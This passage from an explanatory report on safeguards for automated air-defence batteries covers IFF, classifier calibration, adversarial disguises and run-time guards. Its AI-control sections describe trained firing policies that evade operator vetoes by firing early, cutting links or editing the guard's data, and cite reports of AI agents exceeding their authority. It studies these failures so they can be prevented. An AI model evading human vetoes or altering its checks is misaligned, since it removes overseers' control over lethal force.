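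In a commanded abort, a person sends the abort order, as Patriot's operators can. A person can react to something no designer foresaw, such as an airliner straying into the area, but the order has to arrive in time. If an interceptor turns back 2 kilometres away and flies at 600 metres per second, it reaches the launcher in just over 3 seconds. An operator would have to notice the turn, understand it and press the button within that time, so protection against a returning missile has to be automatic.

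Two videos appear to show air defence missiles turning back towards their own side. On 25 March 2018 Saudi forces fired Patriot interceptors over Riyadh at missiles from Yemen, and one interceptor seems to have turned sharply and hit the ground in the city. In a video from June 2022, apparently filmed near Alchevsk in Russian-occupied Ukraine, an air defence missile seems to loop back and explode near its launch point. Video is the only evidence that either missile turned back. Footage from one angle can distort a flight path, and it cannot show whether the guidance, the steering fins or the motor failed.

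If a missile turns back towards its launcher, the device that ends its flight should not depend on whatever caused the turn. A separate motion sensor could trigger the device when the missile's path points towards the launcher. But the trigger must allow legitimate turns, because an interceptor may have to turn sharply to chase a drone that has flown past the base.

An enemy can also attack the abort link. If the missile keeps flying when it loses the signal, a jammer can prevent the operator from stopping it. If it destroys itself instead, a jammer can destroy every interceptor the base launches. A compromise is to let the missile continue without the link, but only for a few seconds and only inside the authorised area. The abort order also needs a secret code so that an enemy cannot forge it.

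Debris is a danger even when self-destruction works. Pieces released 2 kilometres up take at least 20 seconds to fall. Without air resistance, a piece moving horizontally at 150 metres per second would land about 3 kilometres away, the distance to the village. Air resistance shortens that distance, by less for heavy pieces than for light ones. The draft text from the CCW talks accepts either deactivation or self-destruction, but a deactivated missile comes down whole, while a destroyed one scatters debris over a wider area. Over the village, it may be better to steer the missile towards open ground before deactivating or destroying it, if its steering still works.

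### Why silence does not prove hostility

A battery needs identification friend or foe (IFF) to protect a friendly helicopter flying where the battery is allowed to fire, because limits on direction, area and time cannot. In the secure military modes, the interrogator that sends the query and the transponder that answers it both hold secret keys that change regularly, so the interrogator can check that the answer came from a holder of the current key. The delay before the answer gives the aircraft's distance, and the antenna's direction gives its bearing. Software uses the distance and bearing to match the answer to a track.

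If a target sends a valid reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, the weapon should not fire until a person has resolved any conflict between that reply and the classifier's label. This safeguard can fail if the software assigns the reply to the wrong track, a mistake that an operator on the USS Vincennes probably made in 1988, or if an enemy has obtained a working transponder and its keys.

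An aircraft's failure to reply to an identification query is much weaker evidence that it is hostile than a valid reply is that it is friendly. A friendly aircraft may not reply because its transponder is broken or switched off, its crew loaded yesterday's key, or its wing is shielding the antenna during a turn. An airliner answers civil queries but cannot answer military ones, because it does not hold the keys.

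The probability that a track is hostile when it doesn't answer an identification request depends on the mix of traffic. Suppose friendly aircraft answer 95 per cent of the time, enemies never answer, and the radar sees 40 friendly tracks for every hostile one. On average, three of those 41 tracks will be silent, and two of the three will be friendly. The probability that a silent track is hostile is therefore about 0.33, far below the 0.754 needed even to ask the operator about firing. If friendly and hostile tracks were equally common, it would be about 0.95.

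If the battery's own interrogator breaks, the battery gets no reply from any of the 41 tracks. The chance that any one of them is hostile is then still 1 in 41, or about 2.4 per cent, as it was before the query. The crew can detect this fault by putting a test transponder on the control tower and querying it every minute. If the transponder does not reply, the display should show that IFF is out of order, and the battery should stop treating a missing reply as a sign of hostility. The test does not detect a broken transponder on a helicopter, so pilots should also check theirs before entering the battery's area.

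### Safeguards that crews switch off

Crews in wartime are likely to disable a safeguard that often blocks legitimate shots. When American submariners lost faith in the Mark 14 torpedo's magnetic exploder, some disabled it and altered their patrol reports to conceal this. Although the exploder was not a safety device, a crew under attack has the same reason to bypass a no-fire sector if drones seem to be getting through it.

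Safeguards can also fail because they require too much of the crew. The Mk 35 torpedo had one safety switch on its rear section and another on its battery section, and sailors had to set both before loading it. During the trials, destroyer crews kept overlooking the second switch, so their torpedoes did not run. The designers removed the second switch, and reported "material failures" fell sharply, according to NavWeaps. This made the torpedo more reliable but removed a protection against accidentally starting the battery. A single control that set both locks and showed their state might have preserved more protection, as long as one fault could not release both.

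The airfield crew may sometimes have good reason to override a safeguard, for example if the village has been evacuated. The override should apply to one safeguard at a time and expire after a few minutes, and every console should show that it is active. The commander could use a record of each override to identify which limits are badly set. Some limits, including the arming delay and the sector that covers the control post, should have no override.

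The table lists what each measure can and cannot do. Guards around learned components can fail in some of the same ways, but they must handle commands that no one wrote down in advance.

| Safeguard | Failure it stops | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | A jammed rudder or failed gyroscope sends the weapon in a circle | Steering works, but the weapon homes on a friend ahead |
| Depth or speed limit | The weapon selects a friend outside the permitted band | A friend is inside the band |
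| Arming delay | The warhead explodes beside the launcher | The weapon arms, then returns |
| No-fire sector | A gun points at a protected place | The gun's bearings are wrong, or a friend has moved into an open sector |
| Area and time limits | The battery fires outside the commander's authority | A friend is inside the area at the permitted time |
| Automatic self-destruct | A missile flies on after missing or leaves its permitted path | Debris falls on people, or the path sensor is faulty |
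| Commanded abort | A person sees a mistake while the missile is still far from what it might hit | The enemy jams the link, or the operator has too little time |
| IFF | The battery mistakes a friend with a working transponder for an enemy | The friend's transponder or the battery's interrogator is broken |

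## Safeguards for learned systems

A device that stops a circling torpedo can be simple because its designers know what a circling torpedo does. Engineers know much less about what a trained network will do. The airfield's classifier learned in training which patterns separate drones from helicopters, and nobody can extract a complete list of those patterns from the network. The classifier can therefore give a wrong label a confidence score of 0.99. If engineers also trained the battery's firing logic, it could learn to evade the operator's vetoes because doing so raised its training score.

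### What a score of 0.99 is worth

A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right, so that it correctly classifies 99 per cent of the tracks it scores at 0.99. Testers check this by grouping labelled test tracks by score. If 1,000 tracks score about 0.99 and the classifier gets only 940 right, it is overconfident in that range by 5 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured an average gap of about 17 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in one image classifier with 100 categories. They cut it to about 1 point with *temperature scaling*, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the airfield's classifier gives a track a raw score of 6 for "drone" and 0 for "crewed aircraft", and no other label is possible. The standard conversion, 1/(1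 + e⁻⁶), yields 0.9975, which is above the 0.997 threshold at which the battery fires without the operator's approval. If the constant derived from the tests is 2, the result is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.953, and the battery refers the decision to the operator. Scaling changes only the score, so the label stays "drone" even if it is wrong.

The constant holds only for conditions like those in the tests. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues degraded test images with noise, blur and similar damage, and found that calibration generally worsened as the damage increased. Temperature scaling tuned on clean images lost much of its benefit. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks preserved calibration best, but even then it worsened. If engineers calibrated the airfield's classifier on summer recordings, they don't know how often its 0.99 scores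 will be correct in the first winter fog.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The intervention trigger for unfamiliar inputs needs a measurement separate from the classifier's score, which may stay high even when an object is unfamiliar. The probabilities for the airfield classifier's five categories always add up to 1, so its output cannot show that a weather balloon belongs to none of them. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) generated patterns that people could not recognise, and a network assigned them to everyday categories with more than 99 per cent confidence.

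Some detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure how far the numbers a network computes just before its answer are from those it computes for the training examples. Others compare several separately trained networks and flag the inputs on which they disagree. Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

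The score depends heavily on how much the unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data. Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a method called SCALE on a large collection of photographs. It scored above 0.95 when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training set, but only about 0.81 when they were similar. The airfield's hard cases, such as a helicopter with a load slung beneath it or a new model of friendly drone, are similar to the training data.

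Even a good detector raises many false alarms when unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose five in 1,000 tracks are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar tracks and 5 per cent of familiar ones. It will flag about five unfamiliar tracks and about 50 familiar ones. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on networks that can detect the limits of what they have learned, recommends a second measure for such cases, which takes account of how many alarms are genuine. At 8 seconds a check, the 55 alarms would take the operator a little over seven minutes. That is manageable over a quiet week, but during a mass attack each false alarm uses up one of the few checks the operator has time to make.

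Radar classifiers also face a shortage of training data, because few armies have many recordings of real cruise missiles. Engineers can train on simulated returns instead. Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained classifiers entirely on simulated radar images of ground vehicles and, with careful changes to the training, exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on real images. This is an impressive result for training on simulated data, but it still leaves up to one label in 20 wrong, and the test used stationary vehicles rather than moving targets such as drones.

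### Inputs an enemy has altered

An enemy can also search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A road-sign classifier misread it as the sign they had chosen in about 85 per cent of the frames. The researchers had access to the classifier's inner workings, which an enemy might obtain by capturing a battery. Papernot and colleagues showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017) that attackers do not need this access. They sent images to a commercial classifier, trained a substitute on its answers and altered images until the substitute misclassified them. The commercial classifier mislabelled 84 per cent of these altered images.

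To test the classifier in the airfield's battery, an enemy has to fly drones at the battery and see which ones it shoots down, because nobody can send the classifier thousands of images and read its labels. This is slow and expensive, but the enemy needs to find only one paint scheme or wing shape that the classifier labels as a bird.

The main defence against deliberately altered images is to include such images in training, which helps but falls far short of full protection. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74 per cent accuracy on altered images in a standard test that uses small pictures, a record at the time, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90 per cent. The alterations in that test were tiny changes to pixels, and a physical disguise can change an object's appearance much more.

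An enemy could also use the detector to overload the operator. If 20 attacking drones each carry an odd panel, every track sets off the trigger for unfamiliar inputs, and the operator has time to check only six. For this case, the crew needs to have the grouping procedure for mass attacks ready, along with a way to judge tracks without relying on their appearance.

### The drone that never attacked its operator

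In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. The drone earned points for destroying air defences, but a human operator sometimes told it not to fire. "It killed the operator," he said, as quoted by DroneXL (2023). In his account, reported by Gizmodo Australia, trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

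The simulation never took place. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* records the Air Force's denial. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* reproduces his correction: "We've never run that experiment." He added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

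The story is therefore not evidence of what a drone did in a test, but its reasoning can still be checked with invented numbers. Suppose a simulated mission has ten targets worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three. The table shows the score for each course of action as the engineers add 1,000-point penalties.

| What the trained policy does | Points for targets only | Penalty for harming the operator | Further penalty for cutting the link |
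|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Attacks the operator | 100 | −900 | −900 |
| Cuts the communications link | 100 | 100 | −900 |
| Fires before a veto can arrive | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each penalty blocks one way around the vetoes but leaves the next one open. The engineers would do better to penalize the harm that the vetoes exist to prevent. If the three vetoed targets are friendly and hitting a friendly target subtracts 500 points, every course that ignores the vetoes scores 70 − 1,500, or −1,430, which is far below the score for obeying them.

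This works only for harms that the simulation includes. An operator might veto a shot because a school bus has stopped in the village, or because an enemy pilot seems to be trying to land. If the simulation includes neither fact, those vetoes again lower the score. Patching the score cannot be enough, because a human supervisor is there partly to notice what the designers left out.

Hamilton's version also requires that the simulation include the operator as an object that weapons can destroy, that the policy be able to aim at the operator, and that it attack the operator often enough in training for the extra points to affect what it learns. Firing a moment early requires none of these conditions, so it is the more likely fault in a battery with a trained firing policy. It is also harder to spot, because each early shot looks like a fast response.

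### Training that ignores interruptions

One proposed remedy changes how a system learns from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Because of these interruptions, going out earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside even though its owner wanted boxes carried in.

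Their remedy treats an interruption as a temporary, externally imposed change to the robot's own behaviour, and prevents the learning rule from counting it as part of the task. A system is *safely interruptible* if it ends up acting as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. It then has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

Whether a system has this property depends on a detail of its learning rule. Suppose a trained policy at the airfield has aimed at a drone. Firing is worth 10 points, but the operator makes it hold fire three times in ten. It could instead fire too quickly for the operator to veto, which is less accurate and worth 9 points.

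- *Sarsa*, a standard learning method, values a situation by the action that actually comes next. Over many trials, aiming and waiting comes out at 0.7 × 10, or 7. The hurried shot wins.
- *Q-learning*, a close relative, values a situation by the best action available there, whatever the policy was made to do. Aiming and waiting stays at 10, and the hurried shot loses.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard assumptions, and that Sarsa can be made so with a small change to its update rule. They left open whether the same is true of policy-search methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly without building a table of values. Many of the methods engineers now use to train robots and aircraft controllers are policy-search methods.

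The proof also requires that interruptions sometimes fail to take effect while the system is still learning, so that it can explore what happens without them. The chance that an interruption works rises towards certainty only over time. This is harmless in simulation but would be unacceptable on a live weapon.

A more basic limit is that Orseau and Armstrong assume the score is correct. If the score wrongly awards 10 points for shooting down a friendly drone, a safely interruptible policy will not try to avoid a veto, but it will not learn from one either. It will keep proposing the same shot, and someone will have to veto it every time.

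The problem becomes much easier if learning ends before delivery. Engineers can train the policy without interruptions, freeze it, and then add the veto as an outside control, so the policy has no chance to learn to evade vetoes. The drawback is that after a veto is lifted, the drone may be closer than any the policy faced in training, so testers need to try those situations specifically.

### Uncertainty about the objective

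Another proposal would give the machine an incentive to seek human approval before acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot whose objective is to satisfy a human's preferences, but which is uncertain what they are. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to decide whether to allow it.

Suppose a target has a 99% chance of being an attacker and a 1% chance of being a friend. Shooting an attacker is worth +1 and shooting a friend is worth −50. Firing at once is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50, or 0.49 on average. Switching off is worth 0. A perfect human would allow every good shot and stop every bad one, so asking a human first is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0, or 0.99. Asking therefore adds 0.50, all of it from the 1 case in 100 in which the target is a friend.

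Human error eats into this gain.

| Operator | Good shots allowed | Bad shots allowed | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.99 |
| Careful | 95% | 5% | 0.92 |
| Careless | 95% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0.49 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

If the operator is equally likely to err on good and bad shots, asking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate reaches about 34 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. The table leaves out the harm from delay. Including it would lower every figure for asking.

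The paper's model of human error is more favorable than conditions at the airfield would be, because it assumes that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg made mistakes when lives were at stake, because they could not tell which kind of case they were in.

A machine that is certain its target is hostile has no incentive to consult its operator, just as it has none when the operator is bad. It assigns a value of 1 to firing and 0.95 to asking a careful operator, so it fires. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for people of limited rationality. In its model, the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

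A badly calibrated classifier would defeat this scheme. Suppose the true probability that a target is hostile is 0.99, but the classifier reports 0.9999. The machine then calculates a value of 0.995 for firing and 0.950 for asking the careful operator, so it fires. At the true probability, asking was the better choice, with a value of 0.92 compared with 0.49 for firing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine's incentive to ask a human before acting disappears if it treats the human's decisions as random noise. If a simulated operator vetoes three shots in ten at random, whether or not the target is a friend, asking is worth 0.7 × 0.49, or 0.34, compared with 0.49 for firing at once. Engineers who add random vetoes to a simulation, perhaps to make it look realistic, would be training the policy to avoid asking the operator.

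The off-switch game is a sound argument about incentives but does not describe a component that anyone could install at the airfield. The classifier has no objective to be uncertain about, and a policy trained to score points maximises those points. For now, the game's practical use is to show why a referral is worth having and how much of the referral's value depends on the person at the console.

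### A guard outside the learned component

The remedies so far are meant to shape what a system learns. In case they fail, a *run-time guard*, which is a simple, separately verified component, blocks or overrides the learned system's unsafe commands during operation. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), at NASA, describe the common *simplex* arrangement, in which a monitor switches control from an untrusted controller to a trusted one when the untrusted one breaks a safety rule.

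At the airfield, the learned component would only recommend a shot. The guard would control the firing circuit and release a weapon only if each of these checks passes:

1. The launch, the predicted interception point and the missile's path lie inside the authorised area and period.
2. The line of fire crosses no closed sector.
3. No friendly aircraft could be near the interception point when the missile arrives.
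4. The track has not returned a valid friendly IFF reply.
5. The battery is within its limit on the number of engagements.
6. The operator has approved the shot or, in veto mode, has had the full time to object over a working link.

Missing or outdated information counts as a failed check. None of the six checks depends on the classifier's confidence, so even a score of 0.9999 cannot override a failed one.

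The friendly-aircraft check illustrates what data the guard needs. Suppose a helicopter flying at 70 metres per second reported its position 5 seconds ago, and an interceptor needs 8 seconds to reach its target. In those 13 seconds the helicopter could have flown 910 metres in any direction. Allowing another 50 metres for errors in the report, the guard must block any interception within 960 metres of the last known position. If the report is a minute old, that distance grows to 4.8 kilometres, and the guard blocks a large part of the battery's zone. The operator has time to call the helicopter when the target is a drone, but rockets leave too little time for that, so the commander has to clear the airspace beforehand or the guard will leave the base undefended.

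This check protects only friendly aircraft that have reported their positions, so it will miss a helicopter that never did. A crew that treats the absence of a warning as proof that no friendly aircraft are nearby will repeat the Gettysburg's mistake.

The learned component must also be unable to change the guard's data, clock or limits. If a trained policy could delete a helicopter from the list of friends, doing so would raise its score, just as cutting the link did. For the same reason, engineers should be careful about training a policy with the guard switched on. A policy that loses points for each blocked shot may learn which shots the guard fails to block.

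### When the guard has to act

A guard must act before a limit is crossed, because machinery takes time to stop or turn. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for a fighter jet that does this by repeatedly simulating a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the jet's current state. The guard treats that state as safe only if the whole simulated turn stays within the limits and ends in a condition the jet can hold.

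The radius of such a turn is *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *V* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* is the angle of bank. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. A jet flying straight at a boundary must start turning at least that far away, and farther still to allow for rolling into the turn. If the airfield used interceptor drones flying at 50 metres per second with 45 degrees of bank, they would need about 255 metres.

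Singletary and colleagues blend the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre instead of switching abruptly between them. The backup's share is e^(−*βh*), where *h* is the remaining safety margin and *β* is a constant that the designers choose. With *β* set to 1, the backup has 5 per cent of the control at a margin of 3, 37 per cent at a margin of 1, and all of it at 0. Blending suits steering, but a battery either launches a missile or does not, so the release decision has to be a switch.

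The jet's guard also relies on a backup that is safe in itself, a level turn, and a missile battery has no equivalent. Holding fire protects friendly aircraft but lets the rocket through. For rockets, the trusted backup could be the older kind of rule, under which the battery fires based only on speed and ballistic path, within the commander's limits. For drones, no such rule separates friend from enemy, so the backup has to be the operator.

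### What the X-62A flights tested

The US Air Force has tested supervised autonomy on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly. In December 2022, AI agents flew it on 12 test flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's safety trip system with letting engineers revise the agents using flight data and fly them again within hours. In 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, closing to 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots aboard could disconnect the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

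That is a real achievement for machine-learned flying, though the source is an official news release and the whole programme consisted of 21 flights. The flights tested whether software could manoeuvre safely near an aircraft known to be friendly, but did not test whether it could identify an unknown one.

Singletary and colleagues tested their guard on the same aircraft in September 2024. Over five flights and 14 test points, a pilot tried to fly past an altitude ceiling, an altitude floor and a geographic boundary, and the guard prevented it every time. The aircraft did exceed its g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls lagged in ways the guard's model left out. Near the altitude floor, the guard stepped in earlier than it needed to, and when the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the jet bobbed up and down.

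These flights come closest to what the airfield needs, but they leave three gaps. The guard overrode a human pilot rather than an AI. Its guarantees rest on a simplified model that treats the jet as a point and ignores wind. Avoiding other aircraft remained future work. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* had addressed the first and third gaps in 2024 with a guard that steered an aircraft flown by a neural network away from another aircraft, but only in simulation.

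*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a proposed flight test with a guarded network, called for precautions in addition to the guard that an unattended battery at night lacks: daylight, scenarios planned and simulated beforehand, and a safety pilot ready to take over at any time.

Testing in 2026 has mostly advanced capability. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live T-38 jet in eight flights, using a real infrared sensor. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that real sensor data is a harder and more relevant test, since such aircraft had typically flown on simulated data. Lockheed Martin does not say how many attempts failed. The Air Force Test Center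 also reports tests of improved rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits that users set, but gives no results. In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent had flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, with a pilot aboard who could take control by flipping a switch. Its programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how far combat AI can be trusted.

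None of the published accounts describes a guard deciding whether to release a live weapon. The flights are evidence that a guard can enforce a boundary at a known position, but not that it can perform the third check on the airfield's list, which depends on knowing where friendly forces are.

### Sensors that fail separately

A guard that uses the same radar and camera as the classifier can be wrong at the same time. As before, helicopters make 20 flights a day and the classifier mislabels one flight in 1,000 as a drone. Suppose a separate check, such as a radio position report, misses one helicopter in 100. If the two fail independently, they fail together on one flight in 100,000, or about once every 14 years. But if half of the classifier's mistakes happen in thunderstorms that also knock out the radio reports, they fail together on at least one flight in 2,000, or about once every 100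 days.

In the second calculation, the same two devices provide almost none of that protection. An inspector should therefore look for anything that could disable both at once, such as weather, jamming, a shared power supply, a shared clock, or one wrong figure for the direction the battery faces. Separate sensors also help against disguises, because paint that makes a drone look like a bird to a camera does not change its engine noise or radio signals.

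### Freezing the weights

A network's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. The airfield's classifier has frozen weights, so a track that looks the same to its sensors gets the same score in December as in June. If the classifier kept learning, an enemy could influence what it learned, for example by flying harmless drones past the base every evening until it treated them as background.

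By contrast, engineers on the X-62A programme retrained the aircraft's AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. That was reasonable for a research aircraft flying mock dogfights with two pilots aboard, but it does not justify doing the same with a battery on duty.

Freezing the weights is easy to enforce. At start-up, the battery can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights file and refuse to run the classifier if the fingerprint differs from the approved one. The crew should also be able to go back to the previous version. But a frozen classifier becomes outdated as the enemy brings new drones and the base gets new helicopters, and a disguise that works once will keep working until engineers retrain the classifier and the new version is approved. In the meantime, the commander can respond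 without changing the weights, by tightening the guard's limits or sending the affected kind of track to the operator.

Freezing the network also preserves whatever it learned before delivery. If a firing policy learned in simulation to shoot before the veto arrives, it will reliably do the same in the field.

### How far the evidence from general AI agents applies

In 2025 and 2026, general-purpose AI agents several times exceeded the authority people had given them, both in tests and on real computer systems. Those agents could write code, use tools and plan over many steps, so they had many ways around a restriction. The airfield's classifier produces five numbers per track and cannot send messages or alter files. How often general agents misbehave is not evidence of how often the classifier will mislabel a helicopter.

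The evidence is more relevant to a trained firing policy, where training or a stated goal similarly rewards a result that a restriction obstructs. Even there, it supports a design rule but not an estimate of the failure rate. The rule is that designers should enforce limits with something the learned system cannot access, not through its instructions or its score. The evidence would apply almost directly if a military connected a general-purpose agent to the battery's command software, for example to manage the list of friendly aircraft or adjust the commander's limits. The agent could then change what the guard checks against, so no one should give it that access.

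## Testing and approving the system

Someone has to establish that the run-time guard and the frozen classifier work before the battery fires without a human decision on each shot. An assessor deciding whether to allow the night setting needs a claim narrow enough to test. For example, the claim might be that this version of the software, at this base and among this traffic, will fire on a friendly helicopter no more than once in 10,000 flights. With 20 flights a day, that rate would still allow a wrong shot about every 16 months.

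### Tracing one hazard

Hazard analysis lists the ways a system could cause serious harm, what would have to go wrong in each case, and what should prevent it. The Department of Defense directive requires designers to follow Military Standard 882E, the US armed forces' method for system safety. The standard rates each hazard by its severity and probability. Shooting down a crewed helicopter falls into the most severe category because people would probably die.

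If a medical helicopter returns at 04:00 with a dead transponder, it cannot answer the IFF query, but five other safeguards should still keep the system from shooting it down.

| Safeguard | What should happen | Evidence the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder check before entering the area | The pilot finds the fault and radios the tower | Flights on which testers disable the transponder without telling the pilot, with the battery unloaded |
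| Position reports to the guard | The guard blocks any interception near the helicopter | How often reports arrive late or not at all, including from unscheduled flights |
| Classifier | It labels the track "crewed aircraft", which the commander has not authorised as a target | Error rates for this type of helicopter at night, at low level and with loads slung beneath it |
| Trigger for crewed aircraft | The battery holds fire because the track's size and speed fit a helicopter | Radar measurements from every angle, since a helicopter may look smaller from the front |
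| Commanded abort | The operator destroys the interceptor in flight | Timed drills that start without warning |

Testers should test each safeguard with the others switched off. Otherwise, a hundred flights might pass without incident because the position reports worked, even if the classifier was wrong every time.

### Safeguards that share a cause

Multiplying the failure rates gives the chance that all the safeguards fail together only if the failures are independent. Suppose the transponder fails on one flight in 200, the position reports fail on one in 100, and the classifier mislabels one helicopter in 1,000. Leaving aside the other safeguards, multiplying these rates gives a combined failure on one flight in 20 million, or about once in 2,700 years.

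But half of the transponder failures might come from electrical damage that also stops the position reports. Damaged helicopters may fly low, slowly and without lights, so suppose the classifier mislabels one in 20. All three safeguards would then fail together on one flight in 8,000, or about once every 400 days.

Programs written by separate teams can also fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version was reliable over a million test cases, but the versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An assessor should therefore ask for tests that cause the shared fault, such as cutting the helicopter's electrical supply to both radios, instead of accepting a combined failure rate calculated by multiplying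 the separate ones.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound, the largest failure rate that would still produce a clean record one time in 20. It is about 3/*n*. After 20 clean missile firings, this upper bound is still about 14 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or just over four years of helicopter flights at the airfield.

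A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. If engineers fix the fault and retrain the classifier, the count starts again because the earlier trials tested a different system.

By the same arithmetic, testers need about 30 years without a failure to show that failures happen no more than once in ten years. Military Standard 882E gives stricter example figures, under which a mishap is "remote" if its probability over an item's life is below 1 in 1,000. If the battery serves for ten years, showing that a mishap is remote would take about 219 million flights, or 30,000 years, without a failure. The standard would still rate a remote chance of a fatal accident as a serious risk, which an official of suitable rank must formally accept.

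Hazard analysis can make testing manageable. If a wrong shot can happen only when a helicopter's transponder has failed, and transponders fail on one flight in 200, the battery can fire on up to 2 per cent of helicopters with failed transponders and still meet the target of one wrong shot in 10,000 flights. Testers can show this with 150 flights in which the transponder is switched off and the battery doesn't fire. For a target of one wrong shot in ten years, they need about 1,100 such flights, equal to 55 days of the base's traffic.

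The saving depends on the figure of one in 200 being right and on the test flights resembling real returns with a dead transponder. A healthy helicopter with its transponder switched off does not fly like a damaged one.

### Simulation

Testers have to use simulation because nobody will fly thousands of crewed helicopters towards a loaded battery or fire thousands of missiles at target drones. A computer can simulate 30,000 helicopter approaches overnight, varying the angle, fog, load and radar noise until the label changes from "crewed aircraft" to "drone". Testers can then repeat the worst cases with a real helicopter.

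All 30,000 runs use the same model of how a helicopter reflects radar, so they are not independent pieces of evidence about the airfield. If that model leaves out the flash from the rotor blades, every run contains the same mistake. More runs would give a more precise result for the simulator but would not correct the mistake.

Testers can estimate how much this matters by recreating real flights in the simulator and comparing the battery's decisions. The failure rate in the field cannot exceed the rate in simulation plus the rate at which simulation and reality disagree. If 300 recreated flights show no disagreement, the upper bound on disagreement is 1 per cent. The upper bound on the field failure rate is therefore also about 1 per cent, a hundred times the 0.01 per cent that testers appeared to have proved by simulation alone.

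The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is about testing during development. It covers adversarial testing, continuous testing and the use of data to validate models. It also covers "task-based certifications", under which an assessor could certify the battery to engage rockets by itself while the evidence on drones is still incomplete.

### Live trials

Most live evidence about misidentification can come from *shadow mode*, in which the battery processes real tracks and records what it would have fired at, with its firing circuit disconnected. Every helicopter flight is then a trial at no risk to the crew. The flights still have to vary, because if the same three helicopters make all 1,100 silent flights on clear summer nights, the assessor will learn very little about how the battery performs in fog or with a fourth helicopter that has different equipment.

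Live missile firings also test whether the interceptor hits and whether the guard cuts the circuit. Testers should introduce faults before these firings, such as disconnecting the operator's link, giving the guard an old list of friendly aircraft, or entering the wrong bearing for the battery, as the crew that shot down Flight 752 did by accident. An unarmed target drone can stand in for the helicopter.

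The directive also requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". At the airfield, a separate team could spend several weeks looking for a paint scheme or flight path that defeats the classifier. The engineers should not see the team's results until the assessor has recorded them, because a classifier retrained on the test cases will pass those cases whether or not it has improved on others.

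### What a legal review examines

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate, meaning that users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. They also consider severe environmental damage. The protocol does not prescribe a review procedure or require states to publish the result.

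The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon directive requires its own legal reviews. For weapons that need senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before development and another before fielding. The armed forces must also review modifications.

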